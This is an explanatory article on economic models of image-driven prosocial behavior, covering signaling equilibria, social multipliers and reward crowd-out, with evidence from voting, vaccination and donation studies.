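# Social Image and Self-Image in Economic Models of Prosocial Behavior

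## Why people do good deeds, and what image adds

Prosocial behavior, such as donating, voting or helping a stranger, benefits other people at some sacrifice to the person who does it. Economists at first explained it by assuming that some people care about others or enjoy giving. From the 1990s on, other models added image. A good deed is evidence of the doer's character, and people care what others conclude from it (social image) or what they conclude about themselves (self-image). Image motives depend on who can see the deed and what else might explain it, so making a good deed easier can lead fewer people to do it.

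### Postal voting in Switzerland

Switzerland's 26 cantons (states) introduced postal voting one after another between 1978 and 2005. Every citizen automatically received a ballot at home and could mail it back or take it to the polling station as before. This made voting easier, so turnout should have risen everywhere if people only weigh the trouble of voting against its benefits to them.

In *Social Incentives and Voter Turnout* (2010), the economist Patricia Funk found that introducing mail voting in Switzerland had only a small effect on turnout overall, and a worse effect in small communities than in large ones. Citing an earlier version of this work, Bénabou and Tirole report in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) that turnout in small communes fell.

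Funk's explanation is that voting by mail hid who had voted. In villages, where people know each other and gossip about who votes, some residents with little interest in the vote had gone to the polls to avoid the talk, and they could now stay home unnoticed. The blog post *Voting as signalling* (2005) quotes an early draft that describes two opposing effects. Mail ballots raise turnout by making voting easier, but lower it by removing the chance to be seen voting. In a large town, few people would have noticed an absence even before mail voting, so the added convenience has the larger effect there. The draft also reported that the share of voters with a real interest in the vote rose more in small communities, as expected if the people who stopped voting had voted to be seen.

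Other studies of the same reform make it doubtful that postal voting left overall Swiss turnout flat. Luechinger, Rosinger and Stutzer (2006), in *The Impact of Postal Voting on Participation*, estimated that it raised turnout by about 4.1 percentage points, in a period when turnout averaged 43 percent. Hodler, Luechinger and Stutzer (2014), in *The Effects of Voting Costs on the Democratic Process and Public Finances*, put the rise at 4.7 points. This objection applies less to the contrast between small and large communities, because a canton's average combines the two and Funk's model allows turnout to rise in towns while it falls in villages.

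The loss of company at the polls could also explain that contrast. Hodler and colleagues note that opponents of the reform worried about losing the social and ceremonial side of voting in person, and a villager who used to go for the company might have stopped. A newer result is harder to explain that way. Marchese and Schönenberger's *Gender norms, social pressure, and the gender gap in turnout* uses the 1971 referendum on votes for women to measure how conservative each municipality's norms were. Before postal voting, women in the conservative places voted significantly less. Once voting became less visible, the gap between men's and women's turnout shrank by about 80 percent, mainly because more of these women voted. Some of them may have found it easier to vote from home. But if the paper is right about social pressure, visibility pushes people toward whatever their neighbors approve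 of, which in these places did not include women voting.

### Motives that do not depend on image

A villager might vote for several reasons, and image is only one of them. Another is wanting a certain result. Economists call this pure altruism when the result benefits others and the person does not mind who brings it about. If the government taxes a donor one dollar and gives it to a charity the donor already supports, a pure altruist will give exactly one dollar less, because the charity ends up with the same amount either way. In field data, donors cut back by much less. Bénabou and Tirole point out that pure altruism also doesn't easily explain why people contribute in large groups, since one person's contribution hardly changes the total.

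To fit the field data, *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) models donors who also get a "warm glow" from their own gift. Someone else's dollar does not give them that feeling, so they do not treat it as a perfect substitute for their own.

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, tested how strong warm glow is by pairing each participant with a child whose house had suffered a serious fire. Participants could pay for books for the child, and only the experimenters also contributed. The researchers then compared cases in which a dollar had moved from the participant's budget to the child's books. Participants cut their gifts by 97 cents per dollar moved when the experimenters' own contribution was low, almost exactly what pure altruism predicts, and by 82 cents when it was high. The researchers estimated that warm glow carried, on average,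 less than a twentieth of the weight of altruism, and that only 9 percent of participants gave for the glow alone. The setting favored altruism, with one identifiable child and no other donors, and the researchers do not extend the finding to every kind of charity. Still, it is good evidence that some people give because they want the recipient to be better off.

Material reward is simpler. It includes payments, perks and the avoidance of a fine.

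People may also follow a rule because it is a rule. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline versions, 55 to 70 percent obeyed an arbitrary rule even though obeying left them worse off. The researchers treat respect for rules as a motive separate from incentives, others' expectations and concern for others. Obeying an arbitrary rule is poor evidence of kindness, so a wish to seem altruistic can hardly explain the result. Some participants may still have liked to think of themselves as law-abiding, which would also be a form of self-image.

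### What counts as image

A person with an image motive cares what others, or they themselves, believe about their type. The type, which economists often write as *v*, is the hidden trait that an action may reveal, here mainly how altruistic the person is. Social image is what other people believe about a person's type after seeing what the person does. Self-image is what a person believes about their own type. The image concern, μ, is the weight a person gives to being thought good, whether by others or by themselves. Visibility, which covers how likely people are to see or remember the action and how many of them will, scales this weight up or down.

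Writers often use "warm glow" to cover concern for image as well as the joy of giving. Andreoni mentions social pressure and guilt alongside warm glow as reasons for giving other than altruism. Bénabou and Tirole separate a fixed joy of giving, which a person has in any setting, from the pleasure of what the gift shows about the giver, which changes with the setting and with what everyone else is doing. Evren and Minardi (2011) also define warm glow as something the giver values apart from its social implications. On their account, a person with warm glow likes to have the selfish option available, even while planning to turn it down. Someone who gives mainly for image, by contrast, may well prefer never to face the choice.

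If a village put up a screen so that nobody could see who entered the polling station, and changed nothing else, residents who vote to influence the result, for the warm glow, or out of respect for the rule would still vote. So would those who vote for self-image, because they would still know whether they had voted. Those who vote for social image would no longer have a reason to. Weakening the self-image motive requires making it harder for people to infer what kind of person they are from whether they vote, for example by giving them a good excuse for staying home.

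Donors seem to want others to know about their gifts. According to Bénabou and Tirole, anonymous gifts are typically less than 1 percent of donations by number, although they bring the same tax deduction as signed ones. Self-image is harder to observe. Bénabou and Tirole also cite an anonymous survey that asked about 1,300 people what mattered to them in a car. Respondents put environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom, but gave roughly the reverse order when asked about their neighbors' true preferences. That fits a wish to think well of oneself, though some of it could come from a wish to please the survey-taker.

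### Type, prior, updating and equilibrium

A small example can introduce the few tools that models of image share. A family is moving house on Saturday and asks its twenty neighbors for help. Everyone will know who came. Ten of the neighbors are generous and will come in any case. The other ten are selfish and would each pay $10 to avoid helping. Neighbors know their own type but not anyone else's. They know only that half the street is generous, and this starting estimate of one half is called the prior belief.

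After Saturday, the neighbors update the estimate based on what each person did. If only the generous came, they can be sure that every helper is generous and every absentee selfish. Suppose each neighbor's image concern, the value of being seen as certainly generous rather than certainly selfish, is $15. A selfish neighbor who expects to be judged this way gains $15 by coming and loses $10, and so comes.

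But the more selfish neighbors come, the less coming shows about whether a helper is generous. If all twenty neighbors came, the probability that a given helper is generous would be one half. Being seen that way is worth $7.50, which is too little to make up for a selfish neighbor's morning. If only five of the selfish neighbors come, ten of the fifteen helpers are generous. The probability is then two thirds, which is worth exactly $10, so a selfish neighbor is indifferent between coming and staying home. This is an equilibrium because each person does what is best given how others will interpret it, and those interpretations are correct given what people do. Nobody has to do the arithmetic, as long as people have a fair sense of what their neighbors will think.

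The neighbors' beliefs are also correct on average. They assign fifteen people a probability of two thirds and five people a probability of zero, which averages to one half, the same as the prior. Concern for image has led five more people to carry boxes without raising the neighbors' average opinion of one another.

Now suppose the work is no harder and everyone is as kind as before, but there is only an even chance that the street learns who came. Coming is then worth at most $7.50 to a selfish neighbor, so all ten selfish neighbors stay home and attendance falls from fifteen to ten. Funk's explanation for the small communes is similar, except that the reform there also made voting easier, which by itself would have encouraged people to vote.

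The same tools apply to self-image if the audience is the person's own later self. People presumably know why they act at the time, but Bénabou and Tirole argue that they may later forget. A neighbor who went along grumbling, and mostly for show, may a year later remember only having gone, and conclude from this that they are the sort of person who helps. The argument depends on imperfect self-knowledge, because someone who could always recall their exact motives would learn nothing about themselves from their own record and would have no reason to act with it in mind. Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", from 1759, is an older version of this inner audience.

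### Two economic accounts of identity

Economists also call a person's sense of self "identity", and they have modeled it in two ways. *Economics and Identity* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2000) puts identity directly into preferences. A person's utility depends on their own actions, other people's actions and an identity term, *I*. That term depends on the person's social categories, how well the person matches the ideal for those categories, and whether everyone's behavior follows the prescriptions attached to them. For instance, graduates give to their own university, though another charity might do more good with the money. Breaking a prescription hurts in itself. Akerlof and Kranton avoid the word "norm" because economists often use it for rules that people obey for fear of punishment, whereas people in this model mostly obey to maintain their idea of who they are.

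In the other approach, which Bénabou and Tirole developed in a series of papers from 2002 on, identity is a set of beliefs about one's own traits, values and goals. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) explains, in simplified terms, that people in the first kind of model choose their preferences, while those in the second choose their beliefs, within the limits that reality sets.

The belief-based approach can explain why people would give something up to avoid learning about themselves. Someone who already knows their own preferences has no reason to do this, because in a decision that doesn't involve anyone else's strategy, more information is at worst useless. But someone who is unsure of their type and hopes it is a good one could lose that hope by learning more. Bénabou and Henkel describe a person who likes to think of themselves as altruistic but does not feel like giving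 when a charity appeals to them. Ratings of the charity's work are easy to find, but the person does not look, because good ratings would make it hard to refuse and still believe in their own altruism.

In some experiments, people will pay to avoid information about themselves. Bénabou and Henkel describe one by Eil and Rao in which participants who had received bad news about their IQ rank would pay to avoid learning the exact rank, while those who had received good news would pay to learn it. In another, by Müller and colleagues, people who had more children than they had said ten years earlier that they wanted would pay not to be reminded of the number. Neither experiment is about generosity, and Bénabou and Henkel acknowledge that people also avoid information for other reasons. Adding a prescription against looking to Akerlof and Kranton's model would assume the behavior without explaining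 it.

New converts and recent immigrants often affirm their identity most zealously. This makes sense if identity is a belief, because a person who is unsure of it has more to prove. In a model where people receive payoffs simply for belonging to a category, it is not clear why a newcomer would try harder than someone born into the group.

Belief-based models assume that people want to see themselves as generous, brave or clever, but they do not explain why people value these traits or why the trait that matters most varies a good deal between, say, an army and a university. To explain this, economists still need something like Akerlof and Kranton's categories and prescriptions.

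## Social image: good deeds as signals to other people

The neighbors on moving day were either generous or selfish, but in most populations altruism varies by degree. The standard model of social image therefore gives each person a value of *v* from a range. Bénabou and Tirole built a general version that also covers payment, which can make observers doubt why a person acted. *Moral Licensing* (Hong, Tirole and Zhang, 2026) sets out the simplest case, in which each person makes one decision and nobody gets paid.

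### The one-action model

Each person either does a good deed (*a* = 1) or does not (*a* = 0). The deed costs *c* in time, effort or money, and a person with altruism *v* gets a satisfaction worth *v* from doing it. The person's utility is

*u* = (*v* − *c*)*a* + μE[*v* | *a*].

The first part is the direct value of the deed to the person, which is *v* − *c* if they do it and zero if they don't. In the second part, E[*v* | *a*] is the observers' average estimate of the person's altruism after seeing what the person did, and μ is the person's image concern. As in the moving-day example, observers know how altruism varies across the population but not how altruistic any one person is. For simplicity, everyone has the same *c* and μ.

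People may enjoy esteem for its own sake, or want it because it helps them find friends, partners and jobs. The model is the same in either case. Visibility scales μ, so if only half the observers will hear about the deed, the person behaves as if μ were half as large.

A person who acts gets *v* − *c* + μE[*v* | 1], and a person who does not act gets μE[*v* | 0]. Acting is better whenever

*v* > *c* − μ(E[*v* | 1] − E[*v* | 0]).

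The right-hand side is the same for everyone, because observers can only go by what people did and so form one estimate for everyone who acted and another for everyone who did not. This means there is a cutoff, *v*\*. People with more altruism than *v*\* act, and people with less do not. Observers know this as well, so they estimate the altruism of someone who acted as the average above the cutoff, and that of someone who did not as the average below it. The gap in esteem between the two groups is

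Δ(*v*\*) = E[*v* | *v* ≥ *v*\*] − E[*v* | *v* < *v*\*].

A person exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between acting and not acting, so

*v*\* − *c* + μΔ(*v*\*) = 0.

If nobody cared about image, the cutoff would equal the cost *c*. Image lowers it by μΔ.

The esteem gap, Δ, is the sum of honor and stigma. Observers who have not seen what a person did would estimate that person's altruism at the population average. Honor is how far acting raises this estimate, and stigma is how far not acting lowers it. Δ includes both because someone who acts gains the honor and avoids the stigma.

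### A worked example

Suppose every level of altruism between 0 and 1 is equally common and the deed costs 0.8. People above the cutoff *v*\* then have an average altruism of (1 + *v*\*)/2, and people below it average *v*\*/2. The difference is one half wherever the cutoff is, so the equation becomes *v*\* = 0.8 − μ/2.

| Image concern (μ) | Cutoff (*v*\*) | Share who act | Average *v* of those who act | Average *v* of those who don't | Honor | Stigma |
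|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Without image concern, a fifth of the population does the deed. The share rises to two fifths at μ = 0.4 and three fifths at μ = 0.8. The last two rows could also describe a single population in which everyone has an image concern of 0.8. In the first of these rows, there is an even chance that others will learn what a person did, and in the second, they are certain to learn it.

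As more people do the deed, the average altruism of those who do it falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7. Doing it therefore becomes weaker evidence of good character, while not doing it becomes stronger evidence of bad character. When altruism is uniformly distributed, honor falls by as much as stigma rises, so the esteem gap stays at one half.

As μ rises, the mix of motives also changes. At μ = 0.4, half of the people who act have a *v* below 0.8 and would not have acted if nobody could see them. At μ = 0.8, that share is two thirds. Image is worth 0.2 to each person when μ = 0.4, while average altruism among those who act is 0.8. When μ = 0.8, image is worth 0.4 and average altruism is 0.7. Hong and colleagues make the same point more generally, that more visibility produces more good deeds but generosity accounts for less of the motivation behind them.

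If μ reached 1.6, everyone would act. Observers would then never see anyone abstain, so the model must specify what they would think of someone who did. Hong and colleagues assume that observers would put that person's altruism at zero. This is reasonable because the least altruistic person has the most to gain from abstaining.

Image also has a stronger effect when people differ more in altruism, because observers then learn more from a good deed. If altruism ranged only from 0.25 to 0.75, with the same average, the esteem gap would be 0.25, and a given μ would move the cutoff half as far. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, show that this holds more generally, and that greater diversity in a population raises both honor and stigma.

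In the example, observers also know that everyone had the chance to act. In reality, some people were ill, away, or never heard about the appeal. Bénabou and Tirole add a probability that a person was unable to act, and observers cannot check whether this was true of any given person. At any given cutoff, this leaves honor unchanged but reduces stigma, because some of the people who did nothing had no choice. Suppose μ is 0.8 and one person in five has such an excuse. The share of people who act, among those free to do so, then falls from 60 percent to about 53 percent. The calculation changes in the same way if good deeds sometimes go unnoticed. In the opposite case, some people do the deed because they have to, or because it is easy for them that day. This reduces the honor of acting but leaves the stigma of not acting unchanged.

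### When one good deed raises the pressure on others

With a uniform distribution, it makes no difference to the esteem gap how many other people act. With other distributions it does.

Suppose first that the density of people rises with altruism, so that there are few very selfish people and many generous ones. A simple case is a density of 2*v* between 0 and 1, where the average is two thirds. The people below the cutoff average two thirds of *v*\*, and the people above it average (2/3)(1 − *v*\*³)/(1 − *v*\*²). Subtracting one from the other gives

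Δ(*v*\*) = 2/(3(1 + *v*\*)).

The social pressure to act falls from 2/3 to 1/3 as the cutoff goes from 0 to 1. A low cutoff means that many people act, so the pressure is greatest when almost everyone does. Acting then brings hardly any honor, but not acting carries a stigma because only the few most selfish people don't act. When almost nobody acts, there is no stigma, and the honor is only 1/3 because the average person is already quite generous. Each person's good deed therefore raises the pressure on others. Economists call such decisions strategic complements.

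Suppose instead that the density falls with altruism, as 2(1 − *v*), so that most people are fairly selfish and a few are very altruistic. The esteem gap becomes 2/(3(2 − *v*\*)), which rises from 1/3 to 2/3 as the cutoff goes from 0 to 1. The gap is largest when almost nobody acts, because anyone who does must be very altruistic. As more people act, the honor of acting falls faster than the stigma of not acting grows. This reduces the pressure on everyone else to act, so the decisions are strategic substitutes. Hong and colleagues call this case an anti-norm and the previous one a norm.

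The difference affects how people respond to a change in cost. Suppose μ = 1 and there are two populations, one with the rising density where 96 percent act (a cutoff of 0.2) and one with the falling density where 4 percent act (a cutoff of 0.8). Both have the same share of people near the cutoff, so if the esteem gap stayed fixed, cutting the cost by 0.01 would lead another 0.4 percent of the population to act in each. But the gap changes as more people act. In the first population, the newcomers make abstaining look worse, which raises the total increase to about 0.7 percent. In the second, they make acting less honorable, and the total is only about 0.3 percent. Bénabou and Tirole call the ratio of the total increase to the fixed-gap increase the social multiplier. In the notation used here it equals 1/(1 + μΔ′(*v*\*)), where Δ′ is the rate at which the esteem gap changes as the cutoff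 rises.

Most populations probably have many people in the middle and few at either end. The esteem gap is then large when almost everyone or almost no one acts, and smallest somewhere in between. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish "respectable" acts, such as not mistreating one's children, from "admirable" ones, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Failing to do a respectable act brings great stigma, and doing an admirable one brings great honor. Social pressure is weakest for acts that many people do and many others don't, because neither choice reveals much about a person.

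In their earlier paper, Bénabou and Tirole observe that fear of punishment keeps many people from crime, so a clean record brings little honor, while a conviction brings a lot of stigma. Chances to be a hero are rare, and people who never had one have an excuse, so they do not lose esteem. Obeying the law should therefore be a strategic complement and heroism a strategic substitute. They predict that crime will vary more across times and places than heroic acts that are about as rare on average.

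### How several norms can persist

If people care enough about image, complements can support more than one stable level of good behavior in the same population. In the rising-density example, with μ = 3 and a cost of 1.85, even the most altruistic person (*v* = 1) would not do the good deed if nobody could see.

If everyone does the deed, abstaining is a disgrace. The esteem gap is 2/3 and image is worth 2, which is more than the cost, so even a person with no altruism does it. If only people with a *v* above 0.6 do it (64 percent of the population), the gap is about 0.42 and image is worth 1.25. A person right at the cutoff gets 0.6 + 1.25, exactly the cost, and those below the cutoff, more than a third of the population, abstain. Both situations are equilibria for the same population and the same cost.

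Another equilibrium, with a cutoff of 0.25 and 94 percent of people acting, is unstable. If a few more people acted, the pressure would rise until everyone did, and if a few stopped, it would fall until only 64 percent did. Bénabou and Tirole show that when μ is above 6, the partial norm disappears, and for a range of costs the only stable outcomes are that everyone acts or that nobody does.

How observers judge an act depends on what everyone else does. In "Incentives and Prosocial Behavior" (2006), Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why divorce, bankruptcy or not going to church can bring shame in one place and none in another. People need not have any taste for conformity, or any wish to repay others' contributions, as long as they want observers to think well of them. This could also explain a 1967 experiment by Bryan and Test, which the paper cites, in which motorists were more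 likely to stop for someone with a flat tire if they had just seen another driver stop. But seeing someone help might simply have reminded them that helping was possible.

Several norms can persist only if image matters a great deal. With the density used here, they can persist only if no one would do the deed unseen. Bénabou and Tirole prove that for a broad class of distributions there is only one equilibrium if μ is 1 or less. Hong and colleagues assume that image concern is weak enough to rule out multiple equilibria, as do Bénabou and Tirole in their later paper. The social multiplier does not require multiple equilibria, and economists have tested it more directly.

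One test concerns local taxes in Britain. According to Bénabou and Tirole, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) studied what happened when the government replaced a property-based tax with an unpopular poll tax from 1990 to 1993. Before the change, about 97 percent of people paid. Evasion then rose to about 15 percent and was still above its old level in 2009. It stayed higher in the places where it had risen most. The model predicts this if paying tax is a respectable act, because each additional evader makes evasion less shameful for the next. But people may also have learned how to evade and kept doing it, which would produce a similarly slow recovery even if image played no role.

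Jia and Persson's study of couples in China is harder to explain by habit. In these couples, the father belonged to the Han majority and the mother to a minority, and by custom they registered their children under the father's ethnicity. When the government introduced benefits for minority children, more couples chose the mother's ethnicity, and the increase was larger where more families had previously followed the custom. The multiplier implies this result when compliance is high, because each couple that breaks with the custom makes it easier for others to do so.

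A field experiment in Kenya tested the opposite case. In an abstract published by IAST (2021), a research institute in Toulouse, Anne Karing describes a program that offered free deworming treatment to 200,000 adults. In some communities, people who came for treatment received a colorful bracelet or ink on their thumb to show others that they had helped protect the community from worms. The researchers also varied how far people had to travel. Bracelets raised take-up, and the reputational gain from being treated was greater where fewer people came. Deworming seems to have worked as a substitute there, with the honor of being treated counting for more than the stigma of not being treated.

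All of these predictions depend on what people believe others do and think, and those beliefs can be wrong. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott in which Saudi men greatly underestimated how many of the men they knew approved of wives working outside the home. Once the researchers corrected these beliefs, more of the men allowed their own wives to do so. A norm can apparently survive for some time after most people stop believing in it, because each thinks the others still do.

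### Voting mailers in Michigan

The Swiss voting reform made voting easier and less visible, so it is hard to tell how much each change mattered. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports an experiment that changed the visibility of voting but not the effort it took. The experiment covered 180,002 households in Michigan before the August 2006 primary. Eleven days before the vote, each of four mailings went to about 20,000 randomly chosen households, and the other 99,999 households received nothing. All four mailings urged people to do their civic duty and vote.

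| Mailing | What the researchers added to the appeal | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% |
| Civic Duty | Nothing | 31.5% |
| Hawthorne | A notice that they would check public records to study who voted | 32.2% |
| Self | The household's own voting record, and a promise to send an updated chart after the election | 34.5% |
| Neighbors | The records of the household and its neighbors, and a promise to send everyone an updated chart | 37.8% |

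The Neighbors mailing raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points compared with no mailing, and by 6.3 points compared with the plain appeal to duty. Earlier experiments with political mail had usually found effects of less than one point, and even a series of nine mailings had not come close to an eight-point effect. The Neighbors mailing cost $1.93 per additional vote, while door-to-door canvassing typically costs about $20 per additional vote.

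Social image may not explain all of this effect. The Self mailing raised turnout by 2.3 points more than the Hawthorne mailing. Other members of the household would see the chart, but people also saw their own record in print, which may have affected what they thought of themselves. The further 3.3 points from adding the neighbors are better evidence of concern for what others think. But that mailing also showed recipients how many of their neighbors voted, and some people may just like to do what others do. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from social image, but the alternatives would have to be surprisingly strong to account for most of the effect on their own.

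Gerber and colleagues also checked whether outside pressure weakened people's own sense of duty. If it did, people who nearly always vote, and who presumably feel the duty most, should have responded less than people who rarely vote. After accounting for regular voters' smaller room to increase, the researchers found about the same response in both groups. In the model, this is the expected result if image concern does not depend on how altruistic a person is.

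The mailing probably had a larger effect because little was at stake in this primary, which left many people to persuade. The researchers had also excluded anyone who did not vote in the 2004 general election, and households likely to vote by absentee ballot or in the Democratic primary. J-PAL, a research network that summarizes field experiments, reports that the effect faded over time, perhaps in part because a historic presidential contest overshadowed it. Many households that received the Neighbors mailing called the number printed on it to ask to be taken off the list. They evidently felt the pressure and disliked it, though turnout figures don't measure how much the shame bothered them.

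### Vaccination bracelets in Sierra Leone

While the Michigan mailings threatened people with exposure, Karing (2024), in *Social Signaling and Childhood Immunization*, gave parents in Sierra Leone a way to show that they had vaccinated their children. Vaccination mainly benefits a parent's own child, although it also protects other children, so parents could signal that they were caring parents more than that they were kind to strangers. The model works the same way for any trait that people admire. In 79 percent of the communities, people described parents who fail to vaccinate their children as negligent.

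Children there need five vaccinations in their first year. The fourth is due at three and a half months and the fifth, against measles, at nine months. Many parents bring their children late or miss the last visit. Karing randomly assigned 120 public clinics to a control group or to one of three kinds of bracelet:

- At "Signal at 4" clinics, each child received a yellow bracelet at the first vaccination, and the nurse exchanged it for a green one once the child had had the first four on time.
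- At "Signal at 5" clinics, the nurse made the same exchange only after all five.
- At the remaining bracelet clinics, parents chose yellow or green at the first visit and the child kept that color, so the bracelet showed nothing about later vaccinations.

The uninformative bracelet is important because parents might like a bracelet for its own sake, or it might remind them of the next appointment. These benefits would also appear at clinics where the color meant nothing.

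Signal at 5 raised the share of children with all five vaccinations on time from 57 percent in the control group by 13.3 percentage points. The increase over the uninformative bracelet was 10.5 points, so most of the effect came from what the green bracelet showed other people. The share with four vaccinations on time also rose, by 10.3 points, which suggests that parents were planning for the green bracelet months before they could get it. By their first birthday, 78 percent of the children at these clinics had all five vaccinations, on time or not, compared with 69 percent in the control group.

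Signal at 4 raised the share of children with four vaccinations on time by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is surprising at first, because 74 percent of parents already completed four on time, so the minority who did not should have faced considerable stigma for lacking a green bracelet. Both versions made parents think others knew more about their child's vaccinations, so the small effect was not due to people failing to notice the bracelets. Signal at 4 also let parents trade a yellow bracelet for a green one, just as Signal at 5 did, so the appeal of that trade cannot explain why Signal at 5 worked.

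Karing suggests two explanations. Parents may have valued the fifth vaccination more and thought better of others who completed it. Or the yellow bracelet may have been too ambiguous to carry much stigma. To recognize it as a bad sign, an observer had to know the child's age and when each vaccination was due, because the child might just have been too young for a green one. In the survey, parents did find it hard to draw the right conclusion from a yellow bracelet on an older child. Excuses work the same way in the model, protecting people who did not act from stigma without reducing the honor of those who did. If the second explanation is right, visible signs of good behavior work mostly by giving honor, and shaming people for lacking them is harder.

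The effect on vaccination shrank but persisted. At 24 months, 5.1 percentage points more children had all five vaccinations at Signal at 5 clinics than in the control group, though the estimate is imprecise. In a follow-up three years after the experiment, however, Karing, Finetti and Kuloszewski (2024), in *Incentives and Motivation Crowd-Out*, found that parents who had been eligible for a bracelet for an earlier child were less motivated to vaccinate a later one.

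### Esteem from strangers

The experiments with voters in Michigan and parents in Sierra Leone cannot show whether people value esteem when it brings no other benefit, because the participants will meet their neighbors again and a good reputation may later bring them help, trust or business. In *Purely hedonic image concerns and audience size*, Manna and Stringhi (2025) designed a laboratory experiment to test this.

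Researchers had 236 students at Bocconi University in Milan decide how to divide €10 with a charity. Each student could either split the money equally or keep €9 and give €1. They made this choice five times, each time with a different small charity, and the researchers paid out one of the five decisions. In some sessions nobody watched, and in others either two or seven other students saw each choice. The observers saw only an identification code, and the person deciding knew only how many observers there were. Observers could only watch, and they earned €7 whatever the student chose. Impressing them therefore could not lead to a friendship or a favor.

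Students chose the equal split 42.2 percent of the time without an audience and 52.4 percent of the time with one. The difference is only just statistically significant, since a gap this large would arise by chance 4.8 percent of the time if an audience had no effect. Still, the effect is large for such a weak form of visibility, and it suggests that some people want strangers to think well of them even when the strangers will never know who they are. The audience may also have made students more aware of their own standards. Manna and Stringhi treat self-image as the same in all sessions, but they did not measure it.

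The evidence on the size of the audience is weaker. Seven observers raised sharing by 13 percentage points compared with none. Two observers raised it by less, and both that increase and the difference between two and seven observers could be due to chance. The researchers also fitted a single trend to all the sessions, adjusting for women sharing more than men, and found that each extra observer raised the probability of an equal split by about 2.1 percentage points. That fits a model in which μ grows with the number of people watching, but the experiment tested only audiences of zero, two and seven, so it cannot show whether μ grows steadily.

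Concern for social image may not grow in proportion to the size of the audience. Hong and colleagues ask whether a person would be twice as embarrassed in front of six people as in front of three, and suggest that the first person who thinks well of you may matter far more than each one after that. If so, having one friend know about a good deed instead of no one could matter more than having a thousand observers instead of a hundred.

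The effect of an audience depends on who is watching as well as how many. Manna and Stringhi cite two earlier experiments in which economics students were less generous when fellow students could see them, perhaps because they wanted to look clever or to act as their textbooks predict. Partly to avoid this, Manna and Stringhi used a charity and a simple choice between two options, so that giving more could only look like kindness. Outside the laboratory, an audience may also admire something other than generosity, and visibility then encourages that instead, as it did in the conservative Swiss municipalities where women stayed away from the polls.

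## How rewards and publicity cast doubt on a good deed

In the cutoff model, people differ only in how altruistic they are, so a good deed always counts in a person's favor. But someone who gives blood for $50 may care about patients or may just want the money. Bénabou and Tirole showed that, because of this doubt, a reward can reduce the number of good deeds. Publicity raises a similar doubt, since people who do good where others can see may want attention.

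### A second hidden trait

In their 2006 model, each person has a taste for money, written *m* here, as well as a level of altruism, *v*. Someone who contributes an amount *a* receives a reward of *y* per unit and bears a cost *C*(*a*). The person's utility is

*u* = (*v* + *my*)*a* − *C*(*a*) + μE[*v* | *a*, *y*] − λE[*m* | *a*, *y*].

The last two terms are the reputational payoff, which rises with observers' estimate of the person's altruism and falls with their estimate of the person's taste for money. As before, μ is the weight on seeming altruistic, while λ is the weight on not seeming greedy, and visibility multiplies both weights.

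People have practical reasons to avoid seeming greedy. Bénabou and Tirole point out that a greedy person makes a less attractive friend, spouse or official, because others cannot always check what that person does. Caring little about money can also suggest that someone is rich.

Observers know what the person did and what reward was offered, but they cannot see *v* or *m*. They can infer from a contribution only that the person's combined motives outweighed the cost.

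A small example shows how this can make a reward backfire. Half the people in a town have an altruism of 3 and the other half have 0. Independently of their altruism, 30 percent value a reward and the rest do not care about it. Giving costs 4.2. The image weight μ is 0.5, and for simplicity nobody minds seeming greedy (λ = 0).

Suppose first that there is no reward and only the altruists give. Observers put a giver's altruism at 3 and a non-giver's at 0, so the improvement in image from giving is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. An altruist gets 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 from giving, which exceeds the cost. A selfish person would get only 1.5, so he doesn't give. This is an equilibrium in which half the town gives.

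Now the town offers a reward worth 4.3 to those who value it. Everyone who values it gives, because the reward alone covers the cost. If the other altruists kept giving too, 65 percent of the town would give, and the average altruism of givers would be about 2.3. The image value of giving would fall to 1.15, and an altruist who doesn't care about the reward would get 4.15 from giving, slightly less than the cost. So these altruists stop, and only the people who value the reward still give. Half of them are altruists, as are half of the people who don't give, so observers can no longer learn anything about a person's altruism from whether they give.

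| Group | Share of town | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists who value the reward | 15% | Give | Give |
| Altruists who don't | 35% | Give | Don't give |
| Selfish people who value the reward | 15% | Don't give | Give |
| Selfish people who don't | 35% | Don't give | Don't give |
| **Total giving** | | **50%** | **30%** |

The town might instead have started with nobody giving, which is also an equilibrium without the reward. Observers would then put everyone's altruism at the average of 1.5. Even if they were certain that a lone giver was an altruist, the gain in image would be worth only 0.75 to that person, bringing the total benefit of giving to 3.75, which is less than the cost. In that case, the same reward would raise giving from zero to 30 percent. Whether the reward does harm therefore depends on whether people were already giving for esteem.

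The size of the reward also matters. A reward worth 2 would not change the first equilibrium. A selfish person who valued it would get at most 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 from giving and would still choose not to give, so observers could still treat every giver as an altruist.

### The overjustification effect

Psychologists use the term "overjustification effect" for cases in which a reward makes observers, or the person themselves, doubt that the person acted for the deed's own sake. Bénabou and Tirole treat it as a problem of separating a signal from noise. In their general version, people choose how much to contribute, and altruism and the taste for money follow independent normal distributions. The amount by which an extra unit of contribution raises observers' estimate of altruism is then proportional to

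1/(1 + *s*²*y*²),

where *s* is the spread of people's taste for money divided by the spread of their altruism. If both traits vary equally (*s* = 1), a reward of 1 halves the value of a contribution as evidence of altruism, and a reward of 2 cuts it to a fifth.

The ordinary appeal of the reward works against this loss. The table gives figures for a case that Bénabou and Tirole plot, in which *s* is 0.2 and people care a lot about seeming altruistic (μ = 44) but do not mind seeming greedy.

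| Reward | Contribution due to altruism and the reward | Contribution due to image | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| 1 | 7 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 7 | 25 | 14.9 | 39.9 |
| 13 | 43 | 5.7 | 48.7 |

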